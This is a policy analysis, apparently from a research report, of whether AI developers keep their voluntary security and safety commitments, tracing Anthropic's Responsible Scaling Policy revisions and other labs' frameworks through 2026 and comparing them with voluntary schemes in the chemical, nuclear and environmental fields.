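Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to version 3.0 but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company admit its limits than retain a promise it would not honour. They stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and give Anthropic's reasons for going ahead with them.

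They worry mainly about what happens when Anthropic releases a model without adequate safeguards. Under the old policy, this would have been a visible breach, followed by public scrutiny and perhaps action by a regulator. Under the new one, Anthropic can publish a report stating that the risk is unacceptably high and still release the model, and they expect a much weaker reaction. The pause pledge gave the public a definite commitment to hold the company to, which matters more to durability than the small chance that the company would have stopped voluntarily.

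They also fear that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding new reporting. They think Anthropic could have made more promises with little downside, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must get independent review only in narrow conditions.

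How much the promise weakened depends on how firm it was to begin with. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. It also acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have corrected that impression, and they report that some people trust its commitments less as a result. A strict reader would say that a conditional promise became slightly more conditional, while someone who had taken it at face value would say that it disappeared.

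*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes several complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Among other things, Calvin objects that version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give assurance about the risks. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker document for legal compliance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

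Amodei defended the company's decisions, while Calvin objected that version 3 sets fewer of those decisions in advance, so the two lists do not really contradict each other.

### From version 3.1 to the end of 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four more times by July 2026, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may still pause when nothing in the policy requires it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in choosing outside reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, one of the points at which Anthropic recommends SL4-type security to the industry. A model previously met this threshold if it gave significant help to a capable team. It must now be able to stand in for the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, which is a higher bar.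 But the weapons now only have to be comparable to COVID-19, rather than far worse.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and is the latest known version, narrowed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The new version also requires Anthropic to show the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The company's reason was to maintain secrecy as it grew. Keeping sensitive details from thousands of people is a security measure, but it also leaves fewer employees in a position to object.

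On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this on the future models and rate of progress it expected, not on any model it already had. The day before, in a document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

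In such a case, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Alongside this plan, it recommends security at about SL4 to every developer, whereas nine months earlier it would have required this of itself at its higher thresholds. Its pledge to delay while in the lead is also unlikely to apply, because Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

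On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was partly meant to improve the protection of model weights. The company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop the next one.

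So a company that had withdrawn its general pledge to pause later paused anyway, partly to secure its model weights. This fits poorly with the simple argument that weaker promises lead to weaker practice. It fits better with the version set out earlier, because a company about to sell shares has weights and a reputation that are more valuable than ever. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay, but it came after months of public concern about AI agents breaking into other people's systems. The real test of the restricted clusters will come when they slow down research while a rival is ahead.

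Some of the goals that replaced the old commitments have fared well so far, even though they are not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, ahead of a target of January 2027. The system was meant to find everything that the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties could find together. By April the company had also launched its planned security research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. In both cases, Anthropic itself assessed whether it had met the goal.

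### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within a few months of the first one, and both have since changed theirs to take account of rivals' behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that it was not adding meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

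The clause weakens OpenAI's commitment because it lets OpenAI lower its standard when a competitor is careless. But it is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 exception, because OpenAI has to wait until the rival releases its system, while Anthropic could act once a rival was on course to pass a threshold. The public announcement also gives outsiders a date for the change, which a quiet weakening would not.

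Google DeepMind's changes are harder to classify. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, was openly exploratory. The February 2025 revision recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, which gave outsiders a specific standard to judge the company by. But the levels are only recommendations, and SL4 depends on the rest of the field adopting it too. In effect, Google DeepMind began roughly where Anthropic arrived in 2026, treating strong security as a goal for the industry that no company commits to reaching alone.

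Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 commits the company to stop developing any model that crosses its most serious risk threshold, and to protect that model from theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". If that protection becomes unprofitable, a company with such a promise can reduce it without withdrawing the promise.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause, the finding behind the Axios story on companies' retreat from their safety commitments. A panel of outside experts grades the companies for the index, and in the 2025 editions it relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The panel's judgement carries some weight because it compares several developers using the same questions. But it covers published promises,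 and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is an obvious example of the change it describes, so counting the index as a further case would risk counting the same change twice.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, quoted Trump calling it "morally binding".

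The accord, like the 2023 pledge, is a self-commitment. Four of the seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 also signed the accord, but Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection did not. The pledge named particular security measures but provided nobody to check them, whereas the accord focuses on checking. This addresses the main criticism by Wang and colleagues, who found that the White House had created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. However, an auditor still needs a standard to audit against, and if each company writes its own, a company can pass by setting a low one.

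The accord also leaves the older pledge in place, because the signatories intended that only regulation would replace it. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments survived the repeal of the Biden administration's executive order on AI. A self-commitment can therefore outlast a law-like measure if nobody cancels it, though a company doesn't have to do anything for it to survive this way.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like that of employees, and that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic had made that commitment on its own a few weeks before the accord was signed. Amodei argues that recruits and customers reward such examples, which pushes other companies to improve. He does not expect this to be enough, however, and also proposes laws that would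 require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

### Promises weakened and practices dropped

| Case | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its exception for careless rivals and drops distillation from ASL-2 | October 2024 | Promise weakened |
| Google DeepMind attaches security levels to capabilities | February 2025 | Promise strengthened, but conditional on rivals at the top level |
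| Meta publishes its framework | February 2025 | Weak promise from the start |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals' releases | April 2025 | Promise weakened |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | May 2025 | Promise weakened |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge and its own commitment to SL4-type security | February 2026 | Promise weakened |
| Anthropic maintains ASL-3 protections | Since May 2025 | Practice kept |
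| Anthropic brings in embedded evaluators | Autumn 2026 | Practice strengthened |
| Anthropic restricts its computing clusters and delays training | November 2026 | Practice strengthened |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | September 2026 | New promise, too recent to judge |

No case documented here shows a company dropping a security practice it already had. The closest are two procedures that Anthropic loosened, a round of testing every three months and the sharing of unredacted Risk Reports with all cleared staff, but neither protects a model from theft or misuse. Wang and colleagues' scores cannot identify such a case, because a company that never had a control and one that abandoned it would both receive a zero.

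A count of zero is not reassuring, because outsiders cannot see the controls and a company that relaxed two-party authorisation would have no reason to publish the change. The table also relies heavily on Anthropic, which keeps a public record of its own changes. Developers that publish less may well have made as many changes, but researchers would find fewer of their weakened promises.

Among the practices in the table, only the ASL-3 protections have been in place for more than a year. They remained through a complete rewrite of the policy that introduced them, which is evidence of some durability. But Anthropic's business and the value of the weights they protect both grew enormously over the same period, so the company has not yet had to choose between those protections and its own interests.

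## Voluntary standards in other industries

Industries older than AI have run voluntary schemes for decades, long enough for the circumstances that led to them to change. Four American schemes make useful comparisons. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, and chemical distributors followed with a stricter one in 1991. Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In the 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track, which rewarded factories that promised to do more than the law required. All four schemes deal mainly with pollution or accidents. Like the theft of model weights, these do much of their harm to people outside the company.

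### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living near the plants distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. The manufacturers' trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

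The scheme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled no members in the first decade.

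A scheme like this can fail if companies with poor records join to hide among better ones, or if members do less once the label protects them. After an accident, a member could also cite the scheme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This is the reverse of Wildeford's point about negligence, because a weak common standard can protect a careless company in court. Defenders of self-regulation reply that chief executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, that codes change what managers value, and that members learn from one another. If they are right, members should improve faster than other companies even without penalties.

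King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that federal law required plants to report from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured each plant against others of its size and type:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size making those products

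King and Lenox measured a company's improvement as the yearly fall in this figure, averaged over its plants. In their main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second model removed lasting differences between companies by, in effect, comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. In that model, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left in those years, so there was little data for estimating it. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that Responsible Care made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better.

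The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the industry improved faster after 1990 than before. But the members' rate of improvement hardly changed, and most of the acceleration came from companies outside the scheme. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned the public's attention to non-members.

### Why members differ from non-members

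Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members may differ from other companies before the scheme has had any effect. In this case members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, and they polluted more than expected for their size and products. This selection effect can make a scheme look worse than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution join for help or to deflect criticism, or better than it is if the companies that join would have cut their pollution anyway.

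Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. When a company had several plants, they used conditions at its other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey pushes a company to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, though nothing else about that plant has changed. They also used whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

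In a simple comparison, pollution per employee was roughly 20% higher among members than non-members. With the correction, the estimated difference fell to between 2% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. In the main version, the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Much of the apparent harm was therefore due to the kind of company that joined.

When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect vary over time, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable non-members in some periods. An increase of that size would cancel at least a year of progress at the average plant, which improved by 6% a year. However, these results were significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold that would be met one time in ten if there were no real effect. The estimate rose to 15.1% in a larger sample from the same years, which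 makes the increase harder to dismiss as chance.

The effect also varied between plants. The dirtiest ones may have benefited from shared know-how or pressure, while cleaner ones were more likely to join and then let their performance slip. Membership clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

The correction depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. The assumption fails if a company that cleans up in New Jersey uses the same technology in Louisiana, because the two plants are then not independent. Responsible Care might also have led to cleaner technology that non-members copied, which would hide some of the program's benefit, although members should have gained at least as much from the technology.

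Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that managers may have put preventing another Bhopal ahead of reducing pollution, which was not the reason the scheme was created. The record on accidents is better than the record on pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 member plants, depending on the method. The difference makes sense if members mostly kept to measures that were already in their interest, because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and stops production, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

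### What outside auditors changed

The association tightened its oversight gradually. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a hired consultant knew how far each company had got. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to implement every practice, and began naming laggards to one of its committees. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. From 2000 the association ranked members on parts of their performance and shared the ranking with them but not with the public.

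The association announced outside certification in 2002, made it compulsory from 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Laws and regulations already covered 75% of the scheme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). A company that still carried out those activities in 2003 was mostly doing what the law required, so their survival is weak evidence of how long voluntary measures last.

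Many critics had blamed the weak results on the lack of outside checks. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) tested this explanation by comparing members with non-members before and after third-party certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

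The most likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the company still chose the goals. Nash describes the same limit in the optional reviews of the 1990s, which confirmed that a company had a written plan for chemical spills in transit but did not assess whether the plan worked. Alternatively, the law may already have required most of what the auditors checked, which left them little to improve.

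The Responsible Care scheme has lasted. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities are under third-party audit and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. However, the council runs the scheme, and without figures for non-members, the 6% cut does not show how much the scheme contributed.

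### The distributors' code

Responsible Care's one fairly consistent effect was on how manufacturers treated other companies. In interviews Nash cites from 16 mid-sized member companies, managers differed widely in how seriously they took the codes inside their own plants. But all 16 companies now demanded much more of the distributors that carried their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short.

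Distributors soon faced a different audit from every supplier. The National Association of Chemical Distributors created and enforced its own code, the Responsible Distribution Process, partly to replace these audits with a single one. In 1992 the association suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessment, all of which later complied and rejoined. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them.

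By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 inspections and told three companies to correct problems and pay for another visit. Because the audits showed only that a distributor had procedures, several large manufacturers negotiated an additional inspection for sites that handled especially dangerous chemicals. This inspection recorded, for instance, how workers actually unloaded the trucks. The manufacturers paid for these inspections and could read the reports before they signed or renewed a contract.

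Distributors accepted all this, though the law did not require the code, because a distributor that dropped it risked losing its suppliers' business. This supports the narrower form of the fourth premise, that a voluntary promise can last if someone outside the company can punish a breach.

When Nash wrote, nobody had yet measured whether the code made distribution safer. Expulsions also create a selection effect, because the average member looks better once the worst companies leave, even if no company has changed.

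### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

INPO, like Responsible Care, began after a disaster. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and a panel appointed by President Carter recommended a body of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The companies that ran nuclear plants created INPO that year, and utility executives sit on its board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists regular evaluations at every plant, accreditation of training and analysis of events at plants among INPO's main activities. An advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry, reviews its work.

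INPO's evaluations are frequent and cover the whole industry. At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Inspecting a working plant can reveal a badly run control room, which an audit of management documents might miss.

INPO cannot close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied INPO in detail, calling the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat of a shutdown is credible because operators need the government's permission to run a reactor, and the commission rarely has to carry it out.

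Operators' shared reputation also gives them a reason to care about one another's plants. The national commission on the oil spill, which examined INPO as a model for offshore drilling, explained that companies had formed INPO out of self-interest, because an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). The chemical companies had the same motive, but King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. An operator that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose business to one that spent less.

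These conditions explain INPO's long life better than goodwill does. Its members benefit from the inspections, cannot easily avoid them and know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs them. INPO and the commission also prepare some official documents together, including the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

INPO's contribution to safety is harder to establish. Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives the plants' own staff most of the credit. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, almost every company usually joins such a scheme at the same time. That removes the selection effect but leaves no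 non-members to compare with. The regulator also supervised the same plants throughout, so its influence is hard to separate from INPO's.

Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, although TerraPower, which is developing a new reactor design, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Established operators have a business to lose if another company's reactor fails, while a start-up without a working reactor has much less to lose and may prefer to spend its money on building one. If many start-ups stay out, INPO could remain as strict as ever with its members but cover a shrinking part of the industry.

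Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, said that any self-policing body for the oil industry would add to strong federal regulation rather than replace it. Oil companies had adopted a voluntary environmental code in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill, but the commission's *Safety is not proprietary* still concluded that the industry needed to transform its safety culture.

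### A scheme that depended on its sponsor

Performance Track used rewards instead of penalties. Factories that joined got public praise from the EPA, fewer routine inspections and some relief from paperwork. In return, they had to comply substantially with existing law and make progress towards environmental goals they set themselves. About 783 facilities took part over the programme's life, and observers considered its entry requirements ambitious.

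Coglianese and Nash, in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, compared five sets of matched facilities inside and outside the programme and surveyed a larger number. Members performed decently but did not systematically outperform similar facilities. They differed in placing more value on government recognition. A regulator would therefore have had no good reason to treat membership as a sign of low risk and spare members inspections.

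Successive EPA leaders under Presidents Clinton and Bush supported the programme, but the agency ended it under President Obama after eight years. The EPA's earlier 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals lasted about five years. Once the EPA withdrew the rewards, the only reasons members still had to meet the programme's terms were those that had led them to run their factories well in the first place.

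| Scheme | Who could impose a cost | What outsiders checked | What members did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Trade association, which expelled nobody in the first decade | Management systems, compulsory from 2005 | Cut pollution no faster than non-members; probably had fewer accidents | Since 1989 |
| Responsible Distribution Process | Trade association and chemical suppliers | Policies, then systems on site; working practice at some sites | Accepted audits or lost membership; effect on safety unknown | From 1991, still growing stricter in 2000 |
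| INPO | Nuclear regulator | Working plants, about every two years | Improved, according to Rees, but no comparison group exists | Since 1979 |
| Performance Track | EPA, which controlled the rewards | Applications, annual reports and site visits | Performed about as well as similar facilities | Eight years |

### What carries over to AI security

Responsible Care and INPO have both lasted for more than 35 years, but for partly different reasons. Responsible Care let companies move "at the pace that's right for them", according to one of its publications, so members rarely had to choose between the scheme and their profits. Safety frameworks that AI developers write and revise themselves could last for decades for the same reason. INPO and the distributors' code demanded more of their members and had something else to keep them in line.

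The lasting schemes are all in industries where a single failure can damage the whole industry's reputation. This is partly true of AI. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the public would probably become warier of every developer. The theft of model weights is less likely to have this effect, because the thief has every reason to keep it secret and the developer may never discover it. Shared reputation is therefore more likely to make developers keep isolating their test environments than keep protecting their weights from spies.

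INPO and the distributors' code also had powerful outside backers, the nuclear regulator and the chemical manufacturers respectively. AI developers in the United States do not need an operating licence, so a body modelled on INPO would have no equivalent regulator to turn to. The White House accord's auditor has none either. Large customers could apply some of the same pressure as the chemical manufacturers by refusing to buy from a developer that fails an inspection, but they would mainly insist on what protects them, such as the confidentiality of their own data.

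What inspectors check matters as much as their independence. A Responsible Care-style auditor would confirm that a developer has an insider threat programme and reviews it every year. A more useful inspector would try to copy the weights with an ordinary employee's access and see whether anyone noticed. King and Lenox conclude that effective oversight needs "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be honest and knowledgeable enough to find problems. Embedded evaluators come closer to this than auditors who review documents once a year, provided they can examine security as well as the models' behaviour.

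Developers might instead inspect one another through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. There are few of them, as with nuclear operators, and they have expertise that a government may lack. But they compete fiercely, and a company that shows a rival its weakest defences may also reveal trade secrets. Newcomers that stay outside the scheme would also be a bigger problem than in nuclear power, because new AI developers appear much more often.

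The evidence used to judge Responsible Care would be the hardest feature to reproduce in AI security. King and Lenox could find the program's weakness only because federal law made both members and non-members report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Wang and colleagues had no such data on the White House commitments. An AI security scheme could fail as Responsible Care did on pollution without anyone outside being able to tell.

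Publishing every weakness would help attackers, so AI security cannot simply copy the emissions register. INPO offers an alternative model. It gave its assessments to the nuclear regulator, which could act on them without the public needing to read them. For AI, inspectors could confidentially report failed tests, thefts and lapsed controls to a public body, using the same definitions for every developer. That body could publish totals, which would at least show whether members of a scheme were doing better than companies that stayed out.

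## Voluntary action under the threat of regulation

In March 1995 the Wall Street Journal reported that six of the largest American securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to head off legal restrictions. An official of the home appliance manufacturers' association said that companies could avoid regulation only by moving "faster than the government". Such companies adopt voluntary measures because they expect a law to cost them more.

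Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote both examples and work out when the strategy succeeds.

### How a threat produces voluntary action

The model has two groups: companies that pollute, and consumers who buy their goods but dislike the pollution. It runs in three stages:

1. The companies choose how much pollution control to install voluntarily, which may be none.
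2. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a stricter law. To campaign, they have to inform themselves, agree on a strategy and pay for lobbying. The companies lobby against them, and the strictness of the law depends on what each side spends.
3. The companies make and sell their goods, at a cost that rises with the total amount of control, voluntary and compulsory.

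The companies can work out in advance what consumers will do in the second stage. Consumers stay out of politics if

U(Z<sub>V</sub>) ≥ U(Z<sub>V</sub> + Z<sub>M</sub>) − m − f

where U is a consumer's wellbeing after allowing for higher prices, Z<sub>V</sub> is the voluntary control and Z<sub>M</sub> is what a law would add. The last two terms are each consumer's spending on lobbying (m) and share of the cost of getting organised (f). More voluntary control raises both sides, but it raises the left side faster. The companies therefore install just enough to make campaigning not worth the cost, provided that this is cheaper for them than a political fight.

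A simplified example with invented numbers replaces the lobbying contest with a coin toss. Suppose AI developers could protect their model weights at any level from 0 to 10. Each level costs the industry $6 million and is worth $10 million to the public. A campaign for a law requiring level 8 has an even chance of success, and the industry would spend $6 million opposing it. An industry that did nothing voluntarily and fought the law would expect to pay 0.5 × $48 million + $6 million = $30 million. The voluntary level x that just removes the public's reason to campaign satisfies

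0.5 × (8 − x) × $10 million = cost of the campaign

| Cost of the campaign | Voluntary level that prevents it | Cost of that level to the industry | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 6 | $36M | Nothing voluntarily; it fights the law |
| $20M | 4 | $24M | Adopts level 4 |
| $30M | 2 | $12M | Adopts level 2 |
| $40M or more | 0 | $0 | Nothing |

A cheaper campaign makes the threat of regulation stronger, and in the middle rows a stronger threat brings more voluntary protection. The top and bottom rows illustrate two limits that Maxwell and colleagues found. If campaigning costs too much, companies face no threat. If it costs very little, companies would have to concede so much to prevent a campaign that they may prefer to risk a law. For this reason, the researchers warn that subsidising campaigners could reduce voluntary action. They also found that companies can prevent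 a law in more situations if they are allowed to coordinate.

The table also shows what happens when the threat of regulation weakens. Suppose the industry is at level 4 when a government hostile to regulation takes office, and the cost of an effective campaign rises from $20 million to $30 million. Level 2 is now enough, so the industry can save $12 million by dropping two levels, even though each of those levels is still worth more to the public than it costs. If the cost of a campaign reaches $40 million, the companies' only remaining reason to maintain any of these levels is their own interest in protecting their weights.

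However, Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies cannot reverse what they choose in the first stage. For instance, a company might build a control into its plant or sell an environmental group the right to dictate its methods. Measures like these can outlast the threat that produced them. A safety framework that a developer can rewrite at any time does not meet this assumption, so campaigners have much less reason to accept one in place of a law.

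### Toxic releases in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation limited at the time. The federal government began requiring public disclosure of toxic releases in 1987, and by 1992 total releases of these chemicals had fallen by 40%. The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of the population that belonged to conservation groups. Because heavy pollution may itself lead people to join such groups, the researchers estimated membership from other factors and compared those estimates with releases.

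States with higher estimated membership had lower releases. Releases per dollar of goods also converged across all states except Montana. The researchers cautiously suggest that disclosure made campaigning easier almost everywhere, but that it still cost too much in Montana.

Conservation group members are also customers, employees and neighbours, who can put pressure on a company even when no law requires it to act. So the results are better evidence that outside pressure works than that the threat of regulation does. They also come from years when the threat was probably growing, so they don't show whether companies cut back when the threat fades.

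### The 33/50 programme

The EPA started its 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Of the 10,167 companies it invited, 1,294 joined. They had to file a plan, and more than 82% set specific targets, but the EPA could not enforce these. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* noted that companies were free to renege.

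Between 1990 and 1996, participants' releases fell by 59.3%, while other companies' releases fell by 42.9%. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) estimated how much of the fall the programme had caused, using data on 319 manufacturers and 1,257 of their plants from 1989 to 1995. After correcting for selection effects, they estimated that participation cut emissions by more than 45% of the participants' average 1990 emissions, and that 70% to 85% of the effect came in the first year.

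They also found signs of why companies joined. About half the companies in the sample did so, and a company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Although the EPA had said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, by 1995 participation had reduced plant inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. Companies were also more likely to join in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues. Selling directly to consumers made no clear difference. The threat behind 33/50 was thus partly the prospect of new laws and partly closer enforcement of existing ones.

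Estimates of the programme's effect vary widely. Khanna and Damon put it at less than 19% in 1999, while a 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna found that it disappeared once they allowed for changes over time. A review of several voluntary programmes in Resources (2007) found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements, and argued against relying on such programmes to achieve major changes in behaviour. Two of the 17 chemicals were also being phased out under an international treaty on the ozone layer, although they made up less than 15% of the releases.

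The programme ended in 1995, along with the EPA's recognition and any reward for taking part. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. Controlling for membership of Responsible Care, they estimated that participation reduced releases of the targeted chemicals by as much as 66% during the programme and by a further 20% to 30% afterwards. Participants also took more steps to prevent pollution at its source, but this difference faded with time.

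These results suggest that the cuts lasted after the programme ended. Hoang and colleagues also estimated that participants' releases of chemicals outside the programme fell by up to 60% after 1995, which they interpret as new methods spreading from one chemical to others. But such a large fall in releases that nobody had promised to cut may mean that the participants would have become cleaner even without the programme.

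Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence of how long a practice lasts without outside pressure. Plants still had to report their releases every year, so regulators and neighbours could see any reversal. A factory that has switched to a cleaner solvent may also have little reason to switch back, and the size of the first-year effect would fit such changes. Some AI security practices, such as moving model weights to a more restricted computing cluster, are similar. Others, such as two-party authorisation, are easier to drop and harder for outsiders to check.

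### Watching companies and threatening them

A company that joins a scheme may still do little of what it promised. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studies this gap in a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The facilities had committed to police themselves under the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The paper examines whether their compliance then improved, and how this depended on how regulators had treated them.

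Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were also less likely to follow through, which makes self-regulation less useful for reforming the worst companies.

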